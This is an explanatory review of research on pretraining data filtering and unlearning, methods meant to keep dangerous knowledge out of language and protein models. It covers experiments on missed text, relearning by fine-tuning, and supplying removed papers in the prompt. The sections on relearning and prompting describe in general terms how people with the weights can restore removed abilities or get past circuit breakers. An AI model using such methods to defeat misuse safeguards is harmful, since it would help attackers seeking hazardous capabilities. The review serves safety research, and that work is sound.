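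Models of biological sequences, which learn from genomes or proteins instead of text, provide better evidence for inference. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that Evo 2's internal activations can still be used to predict the effects of mutations in viruses about as well as a protein model trained without such filtering. The predictions are poor, with a correlation of only about 0.2, and Princeton CITP considers them far too unreliable for an attacker. Genomes in databases are usually labeled with the organism's name, so excluding a group of viruses should miss less than filtering web text for a subject. That makes it more likely that the model learned something relevant from the remaining genomes.

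*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect this. The paper treats training as a channel that carries information from documents to weights. Let $D_H$ be the harmful documents and $\Theta$ the weights after training. If the filter removes every harmful document, then

$$I(D_H; \Theta) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, the weights reveal nothing about which particular harmful documents were left out. But the model may still be able to perform the harmful task, because harmless documents can teach skills that the task requires. Complete filtering would thus satisfy the strictest definition of a never-exposed model and still leave some dangerous ability in place.

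Both experiments used WMDP, directly or indirectly, to design the filter as well as to test it. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on answers to WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection that includes the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. A filter designed this way should be especially good at removing the knowledge that WMDP covers, but it may be worse at removing dangerous knowledge that the test's writers left out, including the more sensitive material they avoided on purpose.

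Some of the questions may also be too harmless for a good filter to affect. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a review of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, of which the researchers judged 20 not to be dangerous. The model they worked with, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58% on the test. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

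$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

If the model knew all 20 answers, it would score about 37%. These figures depend on one team's judgement of a sample from the cybersecurity test, so they don't transfer to biology. But they show how a model could lose everything dangerous that a test covers and still score well above 25%.

### Later experiments

Later experiments with text have used smaller models. Rathi (2026) filtered individual tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, treated medicine as the unwanted subject. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on a filtered corpus, interrupting the training at intervals with gradient ascent on medical text. They report that this made it harder to teach the models medicine afterwards than filtering alone did. A developer who only wants to keep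 knowledge from an attacker may therefore be able to do better than a model that has never read about the subject.

Researchers have also begun to train biological sequence models with and without the unwanted data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without its data exclusions, because no unfiltered version exists. The researchers therefore trained protein models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering. Chen, O'Brien and their colleagues could attribute a drop in score to the filter because they had also trained models for this kind of comparison. Such comparisons are largely missing from what companies disclose about their own products.

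### What developers disclose

OpenAI has disclosed more about its data filtering than most developers. In 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. According to the model card, OpenAI removed harmful content, especially on hazardous biology, from the pretraining data using CBRN filters it had developed for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the same models, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half.

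Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact stated in one document had a 50% chance of disappearing, but a fact stated in five had about a 3% chance. The cut would mainly have reduced how often well-known biology appeared in the training data, without removing it. In its descriptions of the filter, OpenAI doesn't report how many documents it removed or how the model would have scored without it.

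Although Anthropic ran its own experiment, it discloses less about its products. Its 2026 summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but not the purpose of the classification. Anthropic released the model with protections against chemical and biological misuse, so it evidently doesn't rely on filtering alone. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the training data in the same general terms. According to Anthropic, the two models share the same weights, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The difference between them in those subjects must therefore come from the safeguards, not from filtering.

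Meta says the protections in Muse Spark, its 2026 model, begin with filtering the training data, but gives no details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and left filtering tailored to individual harms for future models.

AI companies may have run better experiments than the published ones. A researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025) said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this work but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright risks. Outsiders can't use a commercial model as a reference for how a model ignorant of a subject behaves unless they know how much text was removed and how an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data scored.

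## How missed text, filtering unit and model size change what remains

Comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model shows how much knowledge survives filtering, but not where that knowledge came from. Researchers can narrow down the source by training several filtered models and varying what the filter leaves behind. Each comparison requires training models from scratch, so most of these experiments use small models and harmless subjects.

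### Filtering documents or tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, pregnancy or public health. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small to have dangerous abilities that a test could detect.

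They compared three kinds of filtering. Suppose a news report about a parade mentions that doctors gave the mayor heparin for a blood clot. *Document filtering* drops every document that a classifier judges to be medical, so it would probably keep this report about a parade, including the mention of heparin. *Loss masking* also keeps the report, but training ignores how well the model predicts the medical words. Those words stay in the model's input, so it can still use them to predict what follows. *Token replacement* replaces the medical words with a placeholder, so they never appear in the model's input.

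Passing mentions like this one are very common. The researchers' token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents in their corpus, but their document filter removed only 18% of documents. At least 59% therefore contained some medical text and still got through. About half of the tokens that the document filter did remove were not medical.

Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens using 600 features that respond to medical text, which they picked from the activations of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels, and its output differed from them on 11% of tokens. When they filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering consistently harmed the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same effect on medicine.

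### Measuring the effect as lost compute

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*. They start from a model's loss on medical papers, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. They train unfiltered models with increasing amounts of compute and plot the loss of each. Then they train a filtered model with compute $C_f$, measure its loss on the same papers, and read off the plot how much compute $C_b$ an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

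$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_b) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C_f)$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token replacement. The document-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute rose roughly with the square of model size. An unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute would therefore have about 330 million parameters, and it would have learned a fair amount of medicine.

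By the same arithmetic, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters and used roughly 1/900 of the largest model's compute. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to come from extending the curve beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. It is good evidence that token replacement removed far more than document filtering did, but its exact value is uncertain.

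### Exams and open questions

The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and the other from the US medical licensing exam. Cloze scoring gave similar results. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

The document-filtered model can score this badly on the exams and still predict medical text fairly well, because a model can learn some medicine and still fail an exam that is too hard for it. In early trials, the smaller models did so badly on the exams, even without filtering, that Rathi and Radford couldn't use their scores to measure the effect of filtering. An unfiltered model with 330 million parameters would probably have scored near chance too.

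The difference was larger on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers about ten times rarer according to the paper's main text, and up to twenty times rarer according to a figure caption. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

Sample answers suggest that the document-filtered model kept a rough outline of medicine, though these are single answers to a few questions. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered that they eat food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The document-filtered model also attributed it to food, but named *Salmonella* and other wrong causes. The loss-masked model attributed it to bullying and social media, and the token-replacement model described botulism as the formation of a larger cell. Asked whether lung cancer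 can be cured, the document-filtered model still listed chemotherapy, radiation and surgery.

At least for the larger models, a simple classifier trained on a token-filtered model's activations could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as one trained on the unfiltered model's activations. Small token-filtered models were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on very little text about a subject may therefore distinguish its vocabulary from other words without encoding the details.

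### Text that the filter misses

To test the effect of classifier errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some token labels, so that the filter missed some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. Even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors made less and less difference. A poor classifier could still work if it was set to remove any token that seemed even slightly likely to be medical, but this also removed more useful text and made the models worse overall. Starting to filter only after 40% of training made the slowdown about ten times smaller.

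Random flips both let unwanted text through and remove other text by mistake. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied only how much unwanted text got through. They trained models with 64 million parameters on short stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the unwanted subject. They knew the language of every story, so they could remove all the Spanish and then add a chosen share back. Adding back even a small share made the model much better at predicting Spanish.

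A small share of a large subject can still be a lot of text. In this experiment, 20% of the Spanish was 144 million tokens, so 1% was about 7 million. A few missed documents may have much less effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted test questions with their answers in the 210 billion tokens they used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four copies of each question raised the model's score by only about one percentage point, while 144 copies raised it by 19. A model of this size would probably learn little from one overlooked page about a virus, but it could learn a lot if the filter missed 1% of virology.

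Shilov and colleagues also propose *selective gradient masking* to cope with missed text. It reserves about 3% of the components in each layer of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on a story labelled as Spanish changes only the reserved weights. For some of the English stories, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other stories, including any unlabelled Spanish ones, train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

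The method works because unlabelled Spanish stories mostly change the weights that have already specialized in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues measure what ends up elsewhere as *leakage*. They find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish as well as the altered model does, and divide this by the number of Spanish tokens that went unlabelled. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the altered model did as well as an ordinary one that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens:

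$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from missed text as it would from any other text. Shilov and colleagues report that two earlier methods of this type also worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

The perfectly filtered model was never exposed to Spanish, and Shilov and colleagues treat it as the ideal, saying they don't aim to beat it. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, their method came close to this ideal, while ordinary filtering fell short. Their model was slightly worse at English, roughly matching the ordinary filtered model after 80% of its training.

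### Knowledge in neighbouring subjects

Spanish can be filtered perfectly because every story is in one language or the other, but biology is harder to separate. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

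The model trained with the strict filter was worse at predicting biology articles, so the neighbouring subjects must have taught some biology to the model trained on them. Conversely, removing only the biology articles made the model worse at predicting medicine, chemistry and environmental science, an example of the cross-influence Triantafillou and colleagues describe.

The experiment doesn't show how the neighbouring articles taught the model biology. An article on an antibiotic might state facts about bacteria, or it might teach chemistry that the model could use to infer them. Some biology articles may also have been misclassified. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models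 predicted text, and they say the models were too small for tests such as WMDP.

GPT-2 also learned from passing mentions. Rathi and Radford recall that it picked up basic French from training on English documents, a few of which happened to contain some French. A filter that judged each document by its main language would have missed these fragments.

Comparing document filtering with token replacement gives some idea of how much passing mentions contribute, since only token replacement is meant to remove them. But the two methods also used different classifiers and removed different amounts of text, so passing mentions can't account for the whole gap between 30 and 7,000.

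### Passages that survive their own deletion

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the retrained-model standard. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, then gave it the first 25 tokens of each document in its training data. In 151,598 cases, it reproduced the next 25 exactly. They deleted every exact copy of these passages, which made up only 0.05% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them word for word.

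Stricter filters worked better but removed much more text. The strictest removed 31% of the corpus by deleting any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the passages. The retrained model then completed only about 1% of the passages.

The passages that survived exact deletion included a widely copied definition of dyslexia and a genealogy website's template, repeated on many pages with different surnames. Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text resembling a few of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of each one. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case where a model had recreated a passage in a more inventive way.

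Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion experiment with 1,000 passages and a different corpus. Their retrained model completed 74.4% of the passages. This high figure is probably because many of the memorized passages were software licences and other standard wording that appears in slightly different forms across the web. The number of passages a model could complete also changed during training, even while it was still being trained on them, so part of any difference between two models may be due to chance.

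Liu and colleagues point out that unlearning researchers would treat these retrained models as the ideal. The results are strong evidence about exact wording but weaker evidence about knowledge. A model can recite a software licence without understanding the law, or explain an experiment correctly without repeating any source. The dyslexia definition is evidence about both, since a model that can complete it has also learned the fact it states.

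In another experiment, they tested whether a model could reconstruct a passage it had never seen intact. They fine-tuned existing models on many damaged copies of a recent text, each with different tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce a passage from copies in which half the tokens were wrong. Models mostly failed when the copies contained only separate chunks of 25 tokens. Scattered mentions on the web are more like these chunks than like damaged copies, so a model would probably have trouble reconstructing a long passage from them, though a single chunk may be enough to teach it a fact.

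### Inference from scattered hints

A person who knew only how far an unnamed city was from Madrid, Berlin and London could work out that it was Paris. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could make similar inferences from their training data. In five tasks, they fine-tuned models on examples that implied a piece of information without stating it. Afterwards, the models could state that information without reasoning step by step. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning sometimes worked where putting the same examples in the prompt had failed.

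Rathi and Radford give this type of inference as a reason loss masking might remove less than token replacement, since a model that reads medical words as context can still learn something about them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports similar findings, including that models can describe the behaviour they were fine-tuned to show.

However, Treutlein and colleagues designed their fine-tuning examples so that many of them pointed to the same conclusion. In a pretraining corpus, the hints might be rare, contradictory or buried in billions of unrelated documents. The experiments show that models can connect hints in favourable conditions, but not how often a filtered model recovers a dangerous fact this way.

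### Removing every relevant document

An older experiment is somewhat encouraging for developers who want to remove a fact completely. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They then chose trivia questions, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and trained a second model on what was left. For a question about where Dante was born, they deleted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

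The second model was much less accurate on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It had trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly weaker overall, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because even the first rarely answered them correctly. The experiment supports removing all the documents that teach a common fact, but provides little evidence about rare facts.

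Although there were only hundreds of questions, removing these documents deleted about 30% of C4, nearly as large a share as the strictest filter of Liu and colleagues removed. Much of the deleted text was irrelevant. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matched documents for another set of questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. But their method ignored a document's main subject, so it also removed passing mentions that a subject classifier might have left in.

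### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size, and concluded that filtering becomes more effective at larger scales. This doesn't mean that a larger filtered model knows less. Suppose the loss on medical text falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and as $bC^{-\beta}$ with it, where $C$ is compute and β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

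If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model's loss would still fall, so it would get better at medicine while falling further behind the unfiltered model. A developer who wants to keep knowledge below a fixed limit needs to measure how much the filtered model knows, which can't be worked out from the slowdown alone.

Larger models may also learn more from text that a filter misses. Kandpal and colleagues found that on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, a model with 176 billion parameters was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately planted documents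 needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. They infer that larger models need more accurate filters. Their own method improved with model size, but only across models of 8 to 64 million parameters.

### Causes that remain mixed together

Experiments have isolated two of the possible causes fairly well, though never with a dangerous subject. The experiment with Spanish stories isolates missed text, because the researchers knew exactly which text got through. The deletion experiments show that near-duplicates can preserve a passage. Passing mentions clearly contribute something, but nobody has varied them while keeping the rest of the training data the same.

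No one has isolated inference in a filtered model either. A researcher could do so by removing every statement of certain facts from a corpus, then training two models. The first would train on the remaining text, including hints from which the facts could be inferred. The second would train on the same text, but with the hints replaced by unrelated text of similar difficulty. The researcher would then give both models the same questions about the facts, preferably without answer options, so that clues in the wording couldn't explain a difference in results. If only the first model answered correctly, it must have inferred the facts.

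## Relearning and in-context tests as standards of comparison

A test score measures a model as it is, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and anyone who can write a prompt can paste in a scientific paper. Two models with the same score may respond very differently to either. Researchers therefore also use a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune a model on text about the removed subject and measure how quickly the knowledge comes back. They usually compare this speed with that of a filtered model, because even a model that has never seen the subject will learn it given enough text.

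### Same outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. Korean was the knowledge to be removed, so the second model was a never-exposed model, which they call an *oracle*. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero, and did the same with a model that started from random weights. All three models then gave practically the same outputs, including the same poor predictions of Korean.

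The researchers next fine-tuned each model on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the model that had started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's rate. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, produced the same pattern.

These results undermine the version of the retrained-model standard that checks only outputs. The formula in *KUDA* and FADE both compare only the probabilities that two models give to each response. The formerly bilingual model would have scored almost perfectly on both, although its Korean was easy to recover. The (ε, δ) definition doesn't have this weakness because it compares the models' weights as well, and training on English alone would almost never produce weights that pick up Korean so quickly. But researchers usually have the resources to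 check only outputs.

Lee and colleagues used *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another, to make unwanted skills harder to relearn. They suppressed the unwanted skill with an existing method, then distilled the result into a model with random weights, which could learn only what the suppressed model displayed. In some tests the new model relearned the skill almost as slowly as one trained on filtered data, which they call the gold standard. The outcome depended on how well the first step had worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the suppressed model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that pushes predictions towards uniform. Distillation gave weaker protection against relearning after RMU than after the other method.

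A version that needs less compute starts from a partly randomized copy of the suppressed model. At its strongest setting, it matched perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. That would be very useful to a developer who can't list every document on a subject. But half of this model's training data was in Korean, whereas dangerous biology makes up far less of a corpus and is harder to separate from the rest.

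### Teaching some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning on an unwanted subject can uncover old knowledge or add new knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, design a test to separate the two. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on some of the facts, $T$, and test it on the rest, $V$. Since retraining on $T$ doesn't teach the model $V$, a model that answers questions about $V$ well must still have had the answers in its weights after unlearning.

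Their definition of removal concerns a single fact. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as before. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948. A model that had really lost the date would have come out the same in either case, apart from the randomness of training. The definition doesn't refer to a forget set, so a model retrained without three of the 40 documents about a virus would fail it. It applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

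Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. In each case they retrained on 628 questions and tested on another 157. They report a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the altered model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

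For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Part of this rate could come from guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a model with none of this knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean that the altered model had kept 83% of the original's above-chance score, and so most of the knowledge.

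Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years to measure what a model without the knowledge would score. A model that had never learned these birth years scored at most 31.2% across several attempts at the same retraining. This is consistent with guessing, because scores on 157 questions typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points by chance, and 31.2% was the best of those attempts. They then taught the birth years to a model by fine-tuning and tried to remove them. Two of the methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, close to the score of the model that had never learned them, but RMU did not. The same two methods had failed on knowledge from pretraining. This result supports the suspicion that success on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, although it comes from a single dataset.

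A high score on $V$ is strong evidence that knowledge remains, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. Uncovering one fact would then not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model, which concealed some people's birthdays but still gave others'. It answered 35% of the questions about the concealed birthdays, and retraining it on some of those birthdays raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't be used on a skill such as programming.

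### How long filtered models hold out

*Deep Ignorance* contains the largest relearning test on a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hazardous biology papers that accompany WMDP, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the models trained on filtered data resisted relearning more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

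The difference was even clearer with harmless text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. The articles could hardly have taught a model the answers, so the circuit-broken model must have kept them. This makes fine-tuning on harmless text easier to interpret than fine-tuning on text about the subject itself. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, also found that harmless text partly reversed unlearning, especially when it overlapped more with the material the model was supposed to have lost.

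O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, particularly on subjects more sensitive than those in WMDP. But they say that nobody yet understands how much effort collecting such text would take or how well it would work.

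Someone who has the missing data can repair a filtered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compared 3-billion-parameter models by how well their predictions ranked laboratory measurements on viral proteins. The filtered model's rank correlation was 0.116 below the unfiltered model's. After further training on the withheld sequences, it was 0.025 above the unfiltered model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

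Document filtering has a smaller advantage in experiments with medical text. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model had. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, the model with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with token replacement needed 13 times as many. Rathi and Radford summarize the advantage of filtering over RMU as about tenfold. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, which would have suggested that it knew the least, but most of that gap disappeared almost immediately.

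Shilov and colleagues measured how much training on the unwanted material their Wikipedia models needed to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU needed 50 steps and 13 million tokens. The strictly filtered model and the one trained with selective gradient masking each needed about seven times as much, at 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

Part of the disagreement over document filtering probably comes from the teams measuring different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked models questions about hazardous biology. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted each next token in medical papers. A model can improve at that by learning how such papers are written, including their headings, stock phrases and statistics, before it has learned much medicine.

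### Models that are harder to teach than filtered ones

In most of these comparisons, an unlearning method can at best match the filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent. Their document filter removed the most medical 20% of a corpus. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. Like Rathi and Radford, they measured how much medical text each model then needed in fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one. The table gives the results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The second column shows how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one at predicting correct answers to medical questions before fine-tuning.

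| Model | Added loss on medical answers | Tokens needed to catch up | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Before relearning, the model treated with RMU appeared to retain the least of the removed knowledge, but it relearned 14 times faster than the model with suppression during training. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold in the largest model. Suppression did only modest damage to other abilities. Loss on general text hardly changed, and loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

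A model's initial score can be misleading, as another of Glarou and Jaggi's results again shows. The algorithm that adjusts the weights keeps running averages of recent changes, and they used separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When the two shared averages, a model with 224 million parameters seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, with an added loss on medical papers of 25 instead of 8. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model needed less medical text to catch up than the one with separate averages. It was also much worse at biology.

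The amounts of text in the table are tiny compared with the roughly 4 billion tokens the filter removed. 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, which can't have replaced all that medicine, so the document-filtered model must have caught up partly by learning the style of the papers. This also helps explain how a filtered model can resist 300 million tokens in one experiment and only 100,000 in another. Style can't explain the whole effect of suppression, though. After Glarou and Jaggi extended the fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one, though no longer worse than the token-filtered one. They trained each model only once and studied only medicine, so the twentyfold figure may not apply to larger models or dangerous subjects.

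### What slow relearning can mean

Whether the suppressed model is a better target than the filtered one depends on why the suppressed model learns medicine slowly. Suppression may have removed medical knowledge that the filtered model picked up from missed documents and passing mentions. If so, the suppressed model is closer to one never exposed to medicine, and is a better target by that standard. Or suppression may have made medicine harder to learn while leaving at least as much medical knowledge in the weights as filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi leave open which explanation is right.

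Their results give some support to the second explanation. Token filtering removes many passing mentions of medicine, but it only doubled the amount of text needed to relearn medicine. They also trained a model to imitate ignorance by copying either an early version of itself or a small model trained on the filtered corpus. Gradient ascent made medicine harder to relearn than this imitation did, for the same loss of general ability. So the resistance seems to come from pushing the model further from medicine than ignorance alone would.

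Slow relearning doesn't prove ignorance. Take a model in which some fact depends on one number, $w$, and suppose that the model stores it as $w = sv$, where $s$ is fixed and training adjusts only $v$. With a step size $\eta$ and a slope of the loss $L'(w)$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\Delta v = -\eta\, s\, L'(w) \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Delta w = -\eta\, s^2 L'(w)$$

A model with $s = 0.1$ changes a hundred times more slowly than one with $s = 1$, even if both start with the same $w$ and give the same answers. An attacker could cancel this by taking steps a hundred times larger, but a real network has billions of weights, and differences among them may be harder to correct.

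*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* applies this kind of objection to *Deep Ignorance*. The paper reports that changing the unfiltered model's parameterization, meaning the way its weights express the same function, reproduces the filtered model's apparent resistance with little compute. It concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once parameterization is taken into account. The paper also constructs the opposite case, a model whose weights contain no information about the harmful documents but which recovers the harmful ability in a single step.

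This is a serious problem for relearning speed as a standard, but it isn't evidence that the filtered models have the missing knowledge after all. The harmless-text result depends on whether the answers come back at all, and in the filtered models they didn't. The objection applies most strongly when slower learning is taken as evidence that one model knows less than another. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, partly guard against this by using the step size that lets each model catch up fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report their main test with a single step size for all models.

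A developer who is about to publish a model's weights has good reason to want more resistance to relearning than a filtered model has, since it makes misuse harder. But this resistance is a separate requirement from ignorance and should have its own test. Retraining a suppressed model on half of a set of independent medical facts, then testing it on the other half, would help to show whether it still has medical knowledge. Resistance can also hinder legitimate work, because a hospital adapting the model to medicine would need more text and computing power, just as an attacker would.

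### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user who already has the relevant text can put it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Experts were supposed to know the answers without the abstract, while other people were supposed to find the questions hard unless they had it, in which case they would be trivial. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models both did well. The filtered models had learned to read scientific English from the rest of the corpus, and filtering was not meant to remove that ability.

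Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts. A filtered model with circuit breaking often failed to give an answer printed in its own prompt, so in this respect it was less useful to an attacker than a never-exposed model would be. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. Matching a never-exposed model is therefore not enough if the developer wants to prevent any help with the subject, and circuit breaking fails when someone can change the weights.

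It is less clear how much help this is. A person who has the abstract can read it, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little when the person could use the same tool directly. Their test partly supports that view, because the abstract makes the answer to every question obvious. But the test doesn't cover tasks where help would be much more useful to an attacker, such as combining several papers, noticing that a method doesn't suit the available equipment, or explaining a failed experiment.

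Critics of filtering expect this weakness to grow. A capable system can search the literature, read what the filter removed, and work out some of the rest from ordinary biology. If developers can reliably stop it from doing that, the critics argue, they could use the same safeguards on an unfiltered model and skip the filtering. The experiments so far provide little evidence about what a far more capable system could rediscover, because the largest language model tested has 6.9 billion parameters and was not trained as a chatbot or agent.

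O'Brien later worried that the paper had been too optimistic. He wrote that filtering prevents learning but is insufficient when anyone can download the weights. He had played down fine-tuning in 2025 because models at the time did not obviously help attackers who already had search tools or the relevant data. That reason weakens as models get better at using the information they are given.

The usual reply is that filtering is one of several layers of protection. If a company runs the model on its own computers, outsiders can't change the weights, and a filtered model has to get the missing information from a search or from the user. The company can monitor both. It could also give only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The critics are right that a company would still need other safeguards, but jailbreaks will sometimes get past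 them, and a filtered model then has less to reveal.

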